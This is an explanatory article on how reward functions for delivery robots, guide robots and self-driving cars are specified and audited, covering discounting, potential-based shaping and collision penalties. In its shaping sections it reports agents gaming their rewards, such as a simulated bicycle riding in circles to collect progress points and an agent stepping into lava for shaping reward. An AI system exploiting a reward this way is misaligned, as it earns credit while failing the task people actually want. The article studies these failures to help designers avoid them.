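# Reward functions for safety-critical robots and navigation agents: how they are specified and audited

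## Reward functions and what makes them safety-critical

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a number, called the reward, that it receives after each action. The reward function is the formula that computes this number. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots to walk, fly, drive or navigate buildings, usually in a simulator first. Training searches for whatever behaviour collects the most reward, so anything the designer wanted but left out of the formula has no influence on the result.

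The state is the robot's situation at one moment, including its position, speed and surroundings. An action is what the robot does next, such as changing speed or heading. A policy is the learned rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. An episode is one run of the policy, which may end when the robot reaches its goal, collides with something or runs out of time. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in an episode.

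A hypothetical delivery robot drives at 1 m/s along a 1 km pavement route. (Real trips can be longer; *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026), a paper on pavement navigation, mentions a couple of miles for a food delivery.) The robot earns 1 point for every 10 m of net progress, or 100 points for the whole trip. It loses C points for a collision, which ends the episode, and earns 0 if it stays parked. Driving back towards the depot reduces net progress, so driving in circles earns nothing.

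The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory. In its general form it includes a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G(τ) = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γᵀ·r_T

Here τ is the trajectory, rₜ is the reward at step t, and T is the last step. With γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards. A delivery without mishap returns 100, and a trip that ends in a collision at the halfway point returns 50 − C. The same policy can produce different trajectories because pedestrians and sensors are unpredictable. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over trajectories weighted by their probability. If the robot collides halfway on a fraction q of its trips and completes the others, its expected return is 100 − q(50 + C).

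Engineers in motion planning and control mostly work with costs, which they minimise. A cost is a reward multiplied by −1; *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares the terms used in several fields. A team that uses no reinforcement learning can therefore make any of the mistakes in its cost function that others make in a reward function.

### The rest of the specification

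The best policy depends on the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode, as well as on the reward function.

*How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, gives a minimal example of how the discount factor γ can change which behavior is optimal. From one state, a learner can enter either of two loops. The left loop gives a reward of 1 on the first step and 0 on the way back, while the right loop gives 0 and then 2. One round is therefore worth 1 on the left and 2γ on the right. The better choice switches from the left loop to the right as γ rises above 0.5, even though the rewards stay the same.

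How far ahead a given γ reaches depends on the length of a time step. Research on driving often uses steps of 100 ms. Knox calculates that with steps of this length and γ = 0.99, a reward 22.9 seconds away keeps 10% of its value, and one 45.8 seconds away keeps 1%. With γ = 0.9, a reward falls to 10% of its value at 2.19 seconds, and with γ = 0.999, at about four minutes.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the delivery robot, whose route takes 1,000 seconds, has only two policies: stay parked, which returns zero, or set off and hit something after 60 seconds. The collision penalty C is 150, and the points for progress and for the collision are the same in all three of the following cases. Without discounting, setting off returns 6 − 150 = −144, so parking is better. With γ = 0.99 and steps of one second, setting off returns about −78, and parking is still better. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 100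 ms, discounting reduces the collision penalty to about 0.24% of its full value, so setting off returns roughly +0.6 and becomes the better policy.

Discounting has a sensible meaning in some problems. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) gives three interpretations, one of which is that 1 − γ is the chance that the episode ends at each step, so a future reward should count only in proportion to the chance that the learner is still there to collect it. Under this interpretation, γ = 0.99 with 100 ms steps describes a task that lasts ten seconds on average, which is far too short for a 1 km delivery. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that γ is also the same in every state and for every action, so it may misrepresent endings that depend on what the learner does, such as a collision.

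Discounting can also favour a fast route over a reliable one. Suppose the robot earned one point on arrival and nothing else, and could choose between a route that takes 1,000 seconds and succeeds 99% of the time and one that takes 900 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. With γ = 0.9999 and 100 ms steps, the slower route is worth 0.364 and the faster one 0.386. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows more generally that when success or failure can end an episode early, maximising discounted return is not quite the same as maximising the probability of success, and that γ = 1 removes the difference. It also shows that if an episode has at most H steps, any γ of at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H) keeps the bias from discounting to ξ or less. For the robot's 10,000 steps and a bias of one percentage point, this bound gives a γ of about 0.999999.

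*Reward Tweaking* (2020) cites a 1962 result by the statistician David Blackwell that once the discount factor γ passes a critical value below 1, every policy that is optimal with discounting is also optimal without it. But the designer isn't given that value, and learning algorithms often become unstable as γ approaches 1. Knox therefore distinguishes two discount factors. The first is part of the problem and determines how to score a policy; he recommends leaving it at 1 for tasks with episodes. The second is a setting of the learning algorithm, in his experience usually 0.99 or lower, which makes learning more stable but trains the policy towards something other than the stated problem. This seems the right approach, if only because a team that scores its finished policies without discounting can see how much performance it has lost to the algorithm's discount.

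The conditions that end an episode also affect which policy is best, and they are easier to overlook. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes which policy is best, but Knox notes that adding the same number to all of them is safe only if all trajectories from a given state have the same length. Goals and collisions cut some trajectories short. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.1 points per second from the delivery robot's reward to discourage dawdling, with C still at 150 and no discounting. If the pavement is blocked, the robot can either wait until the time limit or drive on and hit something after ten seconds. The collision returns −150 (the point earned for ten metres and the point subtracted for ten seconds cancel out). With a time limit of 1,200 seconds, waiting returns −120 and ranks higher than the collision, but with a limit of 2,000 seconds it returns −200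 and ranks lower. Both limits leave ample time for an ordinary delivery, so a designer might well choose between them without much thought. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same outcome for a car behind a static obstacle, where the penalties for delay add up until they exceed the penalty for crashing.

A time limit may also be just a convenient way to restart a simulator when the robot gets stuck. In that case, the learning algorithm should add an estimate of the reward the robot would have received after the cut-off, rather than treat the cut-off as a real ending.

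### What published work writes down

To check a published reward function, a reader also needs the discount factor, termination conditions and time step, but usually won't find them all. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. Thirteen were all the papers they had found at top robotics and machine learning conferences and journals when the survey began, and the other six came from respected venues closer to the car industry's own problems. They examined 10 of the 19 closely, a choice they describe as arbitrary, and wrote to the researchers about anything the papers left unclear. Only one of the 10 thoroughly described its reward function and the three other settings. Knox and colleagues had to piece together the other nine problem descriptions through correspondence.

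Eight of the ten systems used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, though one first author only suspected this value. Of the other two, one used 0.9 and one used 1. Time steps ranged from 33 ms to 2 seconds, and one first author did not know how much simulated time a step covered. The 33 ms and 2-second systems both used γ = 0.99, so the discounted value of a reward fell to a tenth after about 7.6 seconds in the first and about 7.6 minutes in the second. One task had no ending. In another, training had no successful ending, and the simulated car followed a generated route until it crashed, strayed from its path, ran a red light or stopped without cause.

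Knox and colleagues suspect that such gaps accompany faults in the reward function itself. They say they have not tested this, and they could hardly do so with a sample in which only one paper in ten was complete. Faults were still common, as seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison ranked a drive that crashes halfway above staying parked. The sample is small and covers driving research from 2017 to 2020, nearly all of it in simulation, so it does not show how companies specify the vehicles they put on the road.

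### Hand-written rewards in current robots

Designers still write such formulas by hand. In *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog*, Golemo, Moniz and colleagues (2026) built a guide robot for blind people on a commercial four-legged machine and trained its navigation policy in simulation in about ten minutes. The reward function has 14 terms. Eight penalise collisions, one for each pairing of a body (the robot or the person holding its handle) with a thing to avoid (ground off the path, a wall, an obstacle or a pedestrian). One term rewards a moderate forward speed, two discourage sideways movement and turning, and one penalises jerky motion. The last two reward keeping other things out of an inner and an outer circle around the robot and handler. On the real robot, a safety filter separate from the learned policy checks the commands before the legs carry them out and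 replaces any it classifies as unsafe.

Two features of Milo's training affect what the policy learns even though they are outside the reward function. The simulator moves the robot forward by default and the policy only adjusts that motion, so the robot stands still only if the policy cancels it. The simulator also varies where the handler walks. A policy trained with the handler in only one position could earn the same reward in training but steer a real person into a lamp post.

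Larger navigation models tend to learn first by imitation and only later from a reward function. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 100 hours of navigation video and then used reinforcement learning in simulation, because models trained only on recordings were poor at avoiding obstacles and pedestrians. *ABot-N1* (2026) follows the same order with about 30 million examples. Its reward function is a weighted sum of three terms, which measure whether the output has a readable format, how close the chosen target point is to the correct one, and how far that point is from areas the robot must not enter, including vehicle lanes and construction areas. The clearance penalty is constant beyond a safe distance and grows exponentially within it, so a robot passing through a doorway with room to spare receives no extra penalty. In simulated city driving,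 *CORAL* (2026) adds five components (mission progress, route following, safety, smoothness and traffic rules), clips the total for each step to between −10 and 10, and handles events that end an episode separately.

### The true objective, the proxy, and safety

None of these formulas exactly matches the true objective, which is what the designer and the people affected want from the robot, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the delivery robot, the true objective includes bringing a meal to the right door while it is still warm, without knocking anyone over or forcing a wheelchair user off the kerb to get past the robot. The reward function that gives points for metres is a proxy reward, an imperfect substitute that designers use for the true objective.

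Even the harmless half of the proxy gives the same average score, 50 points, to a robot that stops at 500 m on every trip and one that completes half its deliveries and stays parked for the rest. The first robot never delivers a meal. Knox and colleagues raise the same problem for a car's passengers, and say they would much prefer a ride service that cancels half the time to one that always drops them off halfway. They also report finding no research on how to measure how well a reward function fits the interests of the people it affects.

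In a film recommender or a game-playing program, a mismatch of this kind is mostly an annoyance that someone can correct later. A reward function is safety-critical when the failures it may permit are rare, severe and irreversible, and harm people who did not choose the risk.

Such failures are hard to see in the metrics engineers watch during training because they are rare. If a delivery robot collides halfway through one trip in 10,000 and C is 150, the formula above gives a drop in expected return of 0.02 points out of 100. A second policy with twice as many collisions would score another 0.02 points lower, the same amount the robot would lose by stopping 20 cm short of the door. Ordinary variation between test runs would hide a difference that small, so a team that compares policies only by average return could release the more dangerous one without knowing it.

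A collision on the street can cause serious harm that no restart will undo, such as a pedestrian's broken hip. In training, a collision subtracts C points and ends the episode, and the robot starts again at the depot. It may need thousands of collisions to learn this way. A fixed C also gives the same penalty for scraping a litter bin as for injuring a pedestrian, a weakness that Abouelazm and colleagues find in the simplest and most common form of safety term. They looked for a standard that would help and found none. ISO 26262 and SOTIF, two established safety standards for road vehicles, deal with other aspects of safety, and neither defines safety in a way that a designer could turn into a reward function.

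A food delivery robot benefits the company and the customer, but passers-by are the most exposed to its risks. Knox and colleagues count pedestrians, cyclists and residents among the stakeholders in a car's reward function, alongside passengers, manufacturers and regulators. They add that the proper weight of each group's interests will differ from place to place, so someone has to choose those weights. The designers of the guide robot Milo included four penalties for the handler's collisions, separate from those for the robot's own. They did so because earlier guide robots mostly planned a path for the robot itself, and a path that is clear for a knee-high robot can lead the person beside it into a wall.

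## Rewarding the outcome and rewarding steps towards it

Milo's penalties for the handler's collisions measure harm to a person, which matters in itself. The delivery robot gets points for every 10 m so that the learning algorithm has a signal that the robot is heading the right way. The customer wants a meal at the door and gains nothing from the first 990 m. These points are a shaping reward, which is added to guide learning and does not itself measure a wanted outcome. If R is the reward for outcomes and F is the shaping reward, the robot trains on the sum, R + F.

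Two standard textbooks advise designers to do without F. Sutton and Barto, in their introduction to reinforcement learning, write that a reward should express what the designer wants the learner to achieve, not how to achieve it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) takes this to mean that a reward function should contain only the true measure of success. Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence gives almost the same rule for performance metrics in general.

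A designer's idea of how to reach a goal will be wrong in some situations, but the policy is still trained to maximize the reward based on it. Knox and colleagues compare this with a conflict between two real outcomes, using the example of a car that is penalized for both fuel use and crashes. The fuel penalty discourages accelerating, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. If the designer has weighted the two correctly, the crash penalty is far larger and the car accelerates. Giving up some of one real outcome for another can therefore improve the overall result. But when a policy gives up some of a real outcome to collect more shaping reward, its return rises even though the result is worse.

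The usual objection to rewarding only outcomes is that such a reward is often too hard to learn from. Suppose the delivery robot earned 100 points only on reaching the door. An untrained robot that chose at random, every ten seconds, between driving 10 m forward and 10 m back would need about 28 hours on average to reach the customer, even if it never hit anything. Until then, every trip without a collision would score zero, so the algorithm could not distinguish good ones from bad ones. Booth and colleagues note that designers rarely use such sparse rewards, and that Sutton and Barto break their own rule in one example by adding a bonus to encourage exploration. Shaping can also work very well, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites the program that learned the video game Dota 2 as a success.

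Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already reaches the goal sometimes, which imitation training can provide. Sutton and Barto suggest putting hints into the initial policy or the initial value function, the learner's first estimate of how much return each state leads to. A designer who still wants a shaping reward can define it separately from R and remove it before training ends. These suggestions are reasonable, but Knox and colleagues leave it to future work to show that a driving policy can learn from a sound reward function this way.

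### Points for going round in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 m around the starting point, because it collected reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the other half. Some later accounts mistakenly put the circles near the goal.

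The delivery robot would do the same if its designer rewarded movement towards the customer and ignored movement away. A loop of 10 m towards the customer and 10 m back takes 20 seconds and earns 1 point. After 100 loops, or about 33 minutes, the robot has earned as much as it would for a delivery, and it can keep earning until the episode ends. A time limit of 1,200 seconds makes the fault less obvious. The best policy then delivers the meal but spends 200 seconds going back and forth on the way, which raises its return from 100 to 110.

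Discounting limits the reward an agent can collect by repeating a loop, but the limit may still be too high to deter looping. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) studied a simulated agent that crosses a small grid and sees only nearby squares. They calculate that, with γ = 0.99 and a bonus for forward moves only, going back and forth between two neighbouring squares is worth about 2.0, of the same order as reaching the goal. The agent did not learn the task in any of their 20 training runs with this bonus.

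A designer can try to add conditions that stop an agent from circling its destination to collect rewards. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes an agent that moves between street-level panoramas and starts to receive part of the goal reward once it is within 200 m of its destination. It receives this early reward only once at each panorama, and only if it is getting closer to the goal. These conditions prevent circling, but a longer path through more panoramas can still earn slightly more than a short one. The paper reports only the rewards earned at the goal so that this difference doesn't affect the results.

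### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, usually higher for states closer to the goal. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential normally earns points, and moving back costs points. Over an episode of T steps that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

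[γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²·[γ·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term γ·Φ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every other term between the first and the last in this telescoping sum. If the designer also sets Φ to zero in every state that ends an episode, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever route the robot took. All trajectories from the same start gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

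The proof that Klassen (2016) presents in a lecture on the paper reaches this result one action at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and acts in the best possible way afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything that follows:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the brackets add γ·Φ(s′) and take it away again:

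Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The middle two terms inside the brackets are F, so this is the Bellman equation for a robot that trains on R + F. The value of each action in state s in the shaped task is therefore its original value minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the best action doesn't change. Klassen adds that the same relation holds for any policy, so a policy that is near-optimal in the shaped task is also near-optimal in the original.

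Ng, Harada and Russell also show that, without knowing more about the task, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of added reward will leave the best policy unchanged. Other changes can be harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve that task's best policies.

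For the delivery robot, a natural potential is one point for every 10 m of route between the depot and the robot. Without discounting, the robot gains 1 point for driving 10 m forward and loses 1 point for driving 10 m back, so a loop earns nothing overall. These rewards match the robot's original points for net progress, except at the end of the episode.

A potential also serves the purpose that Sutton and Barto intended for initial values. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as starting with Q estimates taken from Φ. The potential can therefore be seen as the designer's first guess at the value of each state, which experience can correct.

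### Giving the points back

Suppose the delivery robot crashes at 500 m. Under the original reward for net progress, it keeps the 50 points it has earned by then. Under the potential form, the crash ends the episode in a state with Φ = 0, so the last step gives 0 − 50 = −50 points and the robot loses everything it earned for progress.

The same happens on a successful trip, because delivery ends the episode too. The designer therefore has to reward delivery separately, say with 100 points on arrival. Over the final 10 m, the robot then gains 100 points for the delivery and loses the 99 collected so far, for a net gain of 1 point. A successful trip still earns 1 point for every 10 m, as before, and the rewards differ only when a trip fails. The table gives the undiscounted returns, assuming that running out of time is a real ending.

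| What the robot does | Forward metres paid, backward free | Net progress, points kept | Potential form, plus 100 for delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives one 20 m loop | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivers the meal directly | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Crashes at 500 m | 50 − C | 50 − C | −C |
| Stops at 500 m until time runs out | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot keeps its points after a crash, C must be more than 50 for a crash at 500 m to rank below staying parked, and almost 100 for a crash just before the door. If the robot loses its points, any positive C ranks every crash below staying parked, but the size of C still determines how much risk of a crash is worth taking to make a delivery.

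When an episode ends only because a time limit restarts the simulator, the designer should leave the potential as it is at the cut-off instead of cancelling the points, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar do.

The guarantee covers only the best policy, not how many times the robot crashes before finding it. Suppose the designer measures the potential from the other end of the route and sets Φ to minus one point for every 10 m still to go, so that it starts at −100 and rises to zero at the door. A crash at 500 m ends the episode and takes the potential from −50 to 0, so the robot receives 50 points of shaping reward for that one step. Shaping adds the same 100 points in total to every episode, whether or not the robot crashes, so the policies are still ranked correctly. But a learner that has seen only a few episodes may respond first to the large reward for crashing.

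Khabibullaev and Dandekar found signs of this in simulation. In one task, the agent had to cross a line of lava through a single gap, and stepping into the lava ended the episode. Halfway along, a step into the lava earned about +0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. With straight-line distance to the goal as the potential, the agent stepped into the lava more than twice as often early in training. In a simulator, these failures waste some computing time, but for a robot that learns on a real pavement they would be a strong reason to measure Φ from the depot.

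The choice of potential also affected how fast the agent learned in their experiments. In the lava task, straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, gave no detectable advantage over no shaping, whereas the length of the shortest open path gave a clear one. Similarly, a potential based on straight-line distance would lead the delivery robot to a railway fence instead of the only footbridge. Even the shortest-path potential failed in some runs of another task, in which the agent saw fewer squares and got stuck in loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one possible cause, a small bonus that this potential adds at every step when γ is below 1, but removing it did not solve the problem.

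### Shaping in published driving research

Few of the driving papers surveyed by Knox and colleagues seem to account for any of this. Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, and think another two arguably did. They admit that the classification is partly subjective, because when a paper never states the true objective, readers have to guess which terms measure it. The 13 papers rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles, staying in the same lane or steering straight ahead.

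Each of these is bad driving in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian at the roadside is behaving unpredictably.

Eight of the 13 were among the 10 papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely. None of the eight explicitly separated its shaping reward from its true reward, and none discussed whether the shaping might change the best policy. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One of these, on a car in a racing video game, also reported that the shaping reward kept the car in the middle of the track, so it did not take the best line.

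Most of the eight also judged their finished policies by some measure other than return. If such a policy crashes often, a reader can't tell whether the algorithm failed to maximise the reward or succeeded in maximising a bad one. Knox and colleagues recommend that designers define the two rewards separately and report the return from each. This takes almost no effort, and it would have revealed much of what Knox's team had to work out by writing to researchers.

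Whether a term counts as shaping depends on the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes lane keeping as following the centre line or another reference path. Distance from that path is the outcome in a test of lane keeping alone, but it is guidance when the task is to drive a passenger to work. On that trip, a driver who moves over to give a cyclist more room has done nothing wrong.

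### Distance from a pedestrian

Knox and colleagues count rewards for keeping away from other vehicles as shaping. *Zero-Shot, Safe and Time-Efficient UAV Navigation via Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Naeem and Haque, 2026), which combines shaping with a separate safety filter for drones, similarly treats clearance from obstacles as a potential and a collision as an outcome. This makes sense for a litter bin, because it doesn't matter how close the delivery robot comes to the bin as long as it doesn't hit it.

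A robot that passes 20 cm from someone with a walking stick may frighten them or make them step aside, even if it never touches them. A useful test is whether anyone would still care about the distance if the robot could never collide with anything. Pedestrians would, so at least part of the distance is an outcome and belongs in R.

A potential cannot make the best policy give people more room. Suppose Φ is the robot's distance in metres from the nearest pedestrian, and there is no discounting. A robot that starts 3 m away, passes at 20 cm and returns to 3 m loses 2.8 points on the approach and gets 2.8 back afterwards. One that passes at 1.5 m loses 1.5 points and gets 1.5 back. Both end up with zero, so the potential adds no reason to pass at the greater distance, though it may help the robot learn sooner to avoid collisions.

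A bonus for every second spent far from people has a different fault, since the robot can collect it by waiting in an empty yard. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), a comparison of rewards for walking humanoid robots, explains that direct shaping rewards the robot's present state, while the potential form rewards an improvement. For pedestrians, a penalty in R that applies only while the robot is uncomfortably close to someone is probably better than either. The designer would have to ask pedestrians what distance is uncomfortable, because the collision record doesn't include that information.

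### A trip that stops halfway

If points are given for net progress, a robot that always stops at 500 m averages the same score as one that cancels half its deliveries. If progress is used only as a potential and the 100 points depend on delivery, the first robot averages 0 and the second averages 50. For meal deliveries, this difference seems to be enough reason to tie the points to delivery.

Knox and colleagues considered rewarding a self-driving car only for arrival but decided against it, because where a trip ends can matter to a passenger in many ways. Someone left 20 m short of the entrance has lost very little, while someone left halfway may be worse off than if the car had never come. The researchers suspect that a stop is usually worth least when it is far from both the starting point and the destination. The importance of arriving also depends on the errand, since a passenger going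 to a drug store may need urgent medication or may only want a snack. The car is unlikely to know which, although Knox and colleagues suggest that passengers could choose to say when arriving is especially important.

The outcome term should be a single reward given at the end of the trip, based on where the passenger gets out. A designer might give 100 points for the destination, 95 for a stop 20 m short of it, 0 for a cancelled trip and −20 for a stop halfway. A car that always stopped halfway would average −20, while one that cancelled half its trips and completed the rest would average 50. No fixed reward per metre can produce these numbers, because it always gives half the distance half the reward of the full trip.

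## How large a penalty a collision should carry

The delivery robot loses C points for a collision, and the earlier examples used C = 150 without justification. Most driving rewards are weighted sums like this one. The designer gives each term a weight, and the robot trains on the total. The weights determine how safety trades off against everything else. With C = 1,000, one collision cancels 10 km of progress, or ten deliveries.

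The same rate applies to small risks. Suppose the last 50 m of the route are crowded. The robot loses 5 points if it stops short and risks a collision if it goes on. With C = 1,000, going on is the better choice if the chance of a collision is below about 0.5%. With C = 150, it is better up to about 3%. The choice of C therefore sets how much collision risk the robot will take, and a designer who picks C by feel probably doesn't realize this.

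### The ordering test and the indifference test

Knox and colleagues propose two tests that reveal the exchange rate before training. The ordering test compares a trip that goes well until the robot crashes halfway with one in which the robot never leaves its parking place. Hardly anyone would prefer the crash, so the reward function should give the crash trip the lower return. The delivery robot's original reward function, which lets the robot keep its progress points after a crash, passes only if C is more than 50.

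A reward function that passes this test ranks a certain crash below not going at all, but real trips carry only some risk of a crash. The indifference test measures how much risk the reward function accepts. It adds a successful trip and asks at what chance of success, p, setting off and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

This value of p, called the indifference point, exists for any three outcomes ranked from worst to best if one accepts the continuity axiom of utility theory. For the delivery robot, solving 0 = 100p + (1 − p)(50 − C) gives p = (C − 50)/(C + 50). With C = 150, p is 0.5, so the robot's expected reward for setting off is as high as for not setting off, even if it crashes on half its trips.

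Strict reward functions all have values of p very close to 1, which are hard to compare. Knox and colleagues therefore convert p into a distance. At the indifference point, the robot completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the crash itself comes after half a route:

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

For the delivery robot, this simplifies to C/100 km. A penalty of 1,000 points requires 10 km per collision. To require 100,000 km, the designer would have to set C to 10,000,000 points, 100,000 times the reward for a delivery.

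Terms that have nothing to do with collisions also change the result. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.05 points per second to encourage faster deliveries and ends the episode after 2,000 seconds. Staying parked now returns −100, a delivery returns 50 and a crash halfway returns 25 − C. With C still at 1,000, p falls from about 0.905 to 0.854. The reward function then requires only about 6.3 km per collision, more than a third less than before, because staying parked is now penalized. The ordering test also becomes harder to pass, since C now has to exceed 125.

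Every crash lowers the return, so training favours a lower collision rate wherever the robot can achieve one while giving up little reward. The indifference point therefore doesn't predict how often a trained robot will crash. The value of C matters most when safety means giving up a lot of reward, for instance when ice covers the pavement and the only safe choice is to cancel. Knox and colleagues point out that human drivers make a similar judgement when they stay at home in severe weather.

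### What published reward functions accept

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated agents to navigate past one another without exchanging plans, a skill robots need among pedestrians. They define the task as reaching the goal in the least time, on the strict condition that agents never collide. Their reward function turns this condition into a penalty, giving 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, a smaller penalty for a near miss and 0 otherwise.

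If we ignore near misses and discounting and assume that a collision ends the trip, setting off and staying put have equal value when 0 = p − 0.25(1 − p), where p is the probability of arriving. This gives p = 0.2. The reward function passes the ordering test, but under it setting off scores at least as well as staying put even if 80% of trips end in a collision. Discounting raises the required p somewhat, because the reward for arriving comes later than the penalty for a crash on the way.

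Knox and colleagues could apply the ordering test to nine of the driving rewards they surveyed, and seven failed. The table gives the undiscounted returns they calculated for three of those seven and for the two that passed. "None" means that driving earns a higher return than parking at any collision rate.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Distance demanded per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
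| City driving, in the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None |
| City driving, with imitation before reinforcement learning | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | None |
| Intersection with a clear view | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| Driving through a crowd | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1.02 km |

(For the crowd-driving crash, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Their figure of 1.02 km follows from about −2,342.)

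The reward function in the second row subtracts 100 points for hitting another vehicle, but it also adds the car's speed in km/h to the reward every 100 ms. At 60 km/h, the car gains 600 points per second and makes up for the collision in a sixth of a second. The original CARLA reward function gives 1 point per metre of progress and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which equals the reward for 0.02 mm of progress. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a flat collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of every other term.

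Knox and colleagues also compared the nine reward functions with police-reported collisions among US drivers. They estimated a rate for drunk 16–17-year-olds by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. All nine reward functions allow more frequent collisions than this. The strictest allows one collision per 1.02 km, which is 2,000 times the estimated rate for drunk teenagers. That estimate is therefore roughly one collision per 2,000 km, and holding the delivery robot to the same standard would require a C of about 200,000.

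These comparisons are rough. One of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, to which road safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues had to assume many of the route lengths, including 20 m for the intersection and 40 m for the crowd, and drivers don't report every minor bump to the police. But these assumptions would have to be very wrong to account for a 2,000-fold gap.

### When a high penalty stops the robot from moving

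Designers have a reason to keep the penalty low. An untrained robot crashes often, so if the penalty for each crash is large, staying parked may score higher than moving under its current policy. The robot then learns to stay parked and never gets the practice it needs to improve.

If the delivery robot collides halfway on a fraction q of its trips, driving scores higher on average than parking only while the collision penalty C is below 100/q − 50. Early in training, a robot that crashes on half its trips will keep driving only if C is below 150. At one crash in 100 trips, the limit is 9,950. With C at 10,000,000, driving scores higher only if the robot already crashes less than about once in 100,000 trips.

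Knox and colleagues reply that these figures are a reason to avoid any fixed, lenient penalty. The value of C that discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the robot currently drives, whereas the true reward function is part of the task and shouldn't change with the robot's skill. They suggest setting the final value of C at the level people would accept in the real world, but starting training with a much smaller value and raising it as the policy improves. The reduced penalty is a temporary form of shaping, and once C reaches its full value, the best policy is the one the designer originally specified.

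This answers the objection in principle, but raising the penalty C gradually doesn't remove the difficulty of learning from rare events. At C = 10,000,000 and one crash in 100,000 trips, the return per trip has a standard deviation of about 32,000 points, while a delivery earns 100. The algorithm would have to detect small improvements in driving despite that variation. Some designers avoid the problem by counting collisions separately and limiting their rate.

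### Penalties for near misses

A robot can also learn from near misses, which are much more common than collisions, if the reward function penalizes them. Without that penalty, a trip on which the robot misses a child by 2 cm scores the same as one on which it gives the child plenty of room. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous term for risky driving.

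The simplest term uses clearance, the gap between the robot and the nearest person or object. Chen and colleagues apply a penalty when two agents come within 20 cm of each other. Their printed formula is 0.1 + d/2, where d is the gap in metres, so the penalty grows with the gap, from about 0.1 just before contact to nearly 0.2 just under 20 cm. They presumably meant 0.1 − d/2, which falls from 0.1 at contact to zero at 20 cm. They also treat 20 cm as the distance to aim for. In one test after the first stage of training, agents passed more than 40 cm apart, which they describe as too much slack.

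Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a pedestrian 3 m ahead walks towards the delivery robot at 1.4 m/s and the robot drives at 1 m/s, the time to collision is 1.25 seconds. A designer can apply a penalty when this time falls below some threshold, and the penalty can be constant or grow as the time shrinks. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer this measure to clearance because a short time to collision always calls for a quick response, while a small gap may be harmless. On a pavement, both measures seem necessary, because a robot that follows half a metre behind someone at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, but the person in front may still find it unpleasant.

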